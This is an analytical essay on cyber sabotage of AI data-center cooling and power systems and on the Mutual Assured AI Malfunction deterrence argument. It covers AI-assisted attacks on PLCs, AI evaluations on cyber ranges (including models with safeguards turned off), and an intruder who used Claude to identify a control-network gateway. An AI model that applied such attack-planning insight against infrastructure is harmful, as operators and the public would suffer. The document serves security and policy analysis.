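Help Net Security reports that an intruder at an Israeli food producer recently changed valve settings in a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder clearly understood refrigeration, but there is no sign that they spent a year studying that building. General engineering knowledge, unlike a site's piping diagram, is useful at other sites. Large chillers also have compressors, so an attacker with this background might damage one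 with little site-specific engineering if its built-in protections allowed it. Damaging most of the chillers on a campus before anyone intervened would be much harder.

### Is sabotage still slow and costly?

Several scholars of international security think cyber sabotage is much less useful than commonly believed. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), argues that Stuxnet was so complicated to prepare that it favored strong states over weak ones, and that it delayed Iran's enrichment only slightly. Max Smeets, in *No Shortcuts* (2022), argues that states struggle to build military cyber forces because they need skilled people and a capable organization, and acquiring tools can't replace these.

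Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains this more generally: attackers want speed, strong effects and control over the result, but gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the others. Industroyer's developers spent years on an automated attack meant to cause physical damage, but the resulting outage was shorter than the one the same group had caused largely by hand in 2015.

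US agencies and Dragos emphasize the opposite trend, toward reusable tools such as Pipedream that require less skill to use. The events of 2026 partly support this view, because attackers reached more facilities than Stuxnet or TRITON did, using mostly commercial or simple tools.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The scholars ask whether an attack achieved something that mattered to the government behind it. The agencies have to protect every utility, so they take even a disabled alarm at a small waterworks seriously. The refrigeration attack succeeded by the agencies' standard, but the spoiled food did not change French policy, and the attackers had little control over which freezers caught fire. An operator worried about a nuisance has reason to heed the agencies, while one worried about losing a campus for months can take some comfort from the scholars.

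The scholars' evidence also has weaknesses. It comes mostly from Iran and Ukraine, and from before attackers had capable AI. Publicly known cases may also be unrepresentative, because successful sabotage can look like a breakdown. Engineers at the Saudi refinery and staff at the Polish heat plant both blamed something else at first. But attacks that planners abandoned as too difficult rarely become public either. Kaspersky's researchers reviewed about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026 and still found many attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy," according to Help Net Security.

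### What AI changes

The best evidence about real attackers is NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory published on August 19. The agencies found attackers using AI to write scripts that look like monitoring tools but can read and change a PLC's memory and control logic. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required," but give no figures. The targets include all models of the S7-1500, which Siemens supplies to data centers, and their safety versions. The agencies list commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors, but not data centers.

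So far, the agencies regard the activity as reconnaissance and practice for later disruption. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) connects it to suspected Iranian attacks on US water systems. It also quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, saying the real lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. That is good advice for now, because the attackers look for PLCs that are exposed or poorly separated from other networks. The scripts mainly save work on communicating with the PLC, which was already the easiest part of an attack.

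AI would make a larger difference if it supplied knowledge of the plant. An early sign of this came from the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which an intruder entered during a campaign from December 2025 to February 2026. Help Net Security reports that the intruder was looking for data to steal and had no particular interest in industrial equipment. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identified a gateway to the control network and explained why it was valuable. The intruder tried to get through but failed because the utility had good passwords, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

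Laboratory tests suggest that newer models can do much more. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American one 5.2%. But Frenos gave the models information about the targets, so the study doesn't show whether they could have collected it themselves. Also, none of the plans had to work on real equipment.

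The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. This is good evidence that AI can shorten the work of understanding unfamiliar controllers. But making a machine move on command shows at most device transfer. At a campus, an attacker would also have to overcome the spare machines, the interlocks and the staff.

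The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed in the office-network part of the range rather than at the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. No later result on Cooling Tower seems to be public, so this one probably understates what current models can do.

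AISI's newest result is about network access. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the better model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

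The saving at a real campus would be smaller because, as Zorz notes, the simulated network was small, nobody was monitoring it, one Windows protection was off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also contained no industrial equipment. Even so, a tool that can do comparable work on a smaller network in a day could save much of the time that gaining access took at the Saudi refinery. AISI expects that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results further.

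AI's effect on timing and testing is the least clear. A model can check its own code for the sort of mistakes that spoiled Industroyer, and might build a simulation of a cooling plant from stolen drawings. But the drawings may not match what the installers built, and the simulation would repeat any errors in them. The attacker also still can't find out how fast the staff will react without alerting them.

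AI also saves defenders time. Anthropic describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to speed up simulated attacks on a model water treatment plant, so researchers could repeat an attack after each change to the defenses. CESER, the US Department of Energy's office for energy security, has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents on power systems (CESER, 2026). Unlike an intruder, a campus operator has the correct drawings and permission to test, so the same AI model should be more useful to the operator.

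### An estimate for one campus

The ranges below are judgements. They assume a capable, well-funded group that starts without access, can use current tools and AI, and faces a campus with reasonably good security and no controllers on the internet.

| Outcome | Likely preparation | What the estimate depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | One week to two months | How well the operator separates the control network from the office network |
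| Outage of hours in at least one building | Two months to a year | How many machines share a password, program or supervisor |
| Lasting damage to much of the power or cooling plant | One to three years, with a good chance of failure | Hardwired protections and how soon staff notice |

The middle row matches Lviv and the October 2022 outage fairly well. The last row is the least certain, because Stuxnet is the only case in the table above in which attackers probably did lasting damage across much of a plant on purpose. All three ranges could already be too long because of AI. The lower ends are more believable for a group that has attacked similar cooling or power equipment before.

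Most of the engineering for an attack on one AI campus would be site-specific, perhaps two-thirds of it for an outage and more for lasting damage. At a second campus with the same owner, integrator and equipment, an attacker might have to repeat less than half of the work. At a campus with a different design, little would carry over except the tools and general engineering knowledge.

On-site power could shorten the time an attacker needs to cause an outage. In 2026, a cyberattack shut down a power plant in the United Kingdom. TrendAI, a security company, notes that the plant was reportedly small and that the national system was never at risk. A campus that runs independently of the grid has no national system to fall back on, so losing a plant of that size could matter much more there. But such attacks can fail, as did a 2025 attempt by pro-Russian hackers to disable a thermal power plant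 in western Sweden, according to the SANS Institute.

### Could rival states readily sabotage an AI project?

These estimates bear on the deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable its project first. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and contends that this situation already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The rivals' options escalate from covert interference to cyberattacks on cooling systems and nearby power plants, and then to physical attacks on data centers.

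A major state could spend a year preparing, and could start long before it needed the result. But a threat deters only if the attack would work when needed. Smeets has argued that cyber weapons lose their effectiveness quickly, and the same applies to access, since an operator who changes passwords or replaces a firewall may shut out an intruder without knowing it. The state would have to keep renewing its access to every important campus, risking discovery each time.

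An outage of several hours is the easiest outcome to prepare, but it would barely delay a training job that can resume from a saved copy. To set a project back by months, attackers would need to cause lasting damage, probably at more than one campus. History suggests that preparing such damage is slow and unreliable.

Critics of the paper have raised related doubts. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) argues that states could not be confident enough in sabotage for it to deter as nuclear weapons do. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a rival may not be able to see how close a project is to success, and could attack too early or too late. A preparation time of a year or more makes this problem worse, because the rival has to begin before there is much to see.

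The paper's strongest defense is that it doesn't rely on attacks on cooling and power alone, since a state could also recruit an insider, bomb a substation, or tamper with the computing itself. Tampering with computing has a precedent in fast16, a program whose main components date from 2005. Help Net Security reports that it quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations, apparently including ones relevant to nuclear weapons, without touching any machinery. Equivalent tampering with an AI training run would need a different kind of expertise, and good interlocks in the plant room would not stop it.
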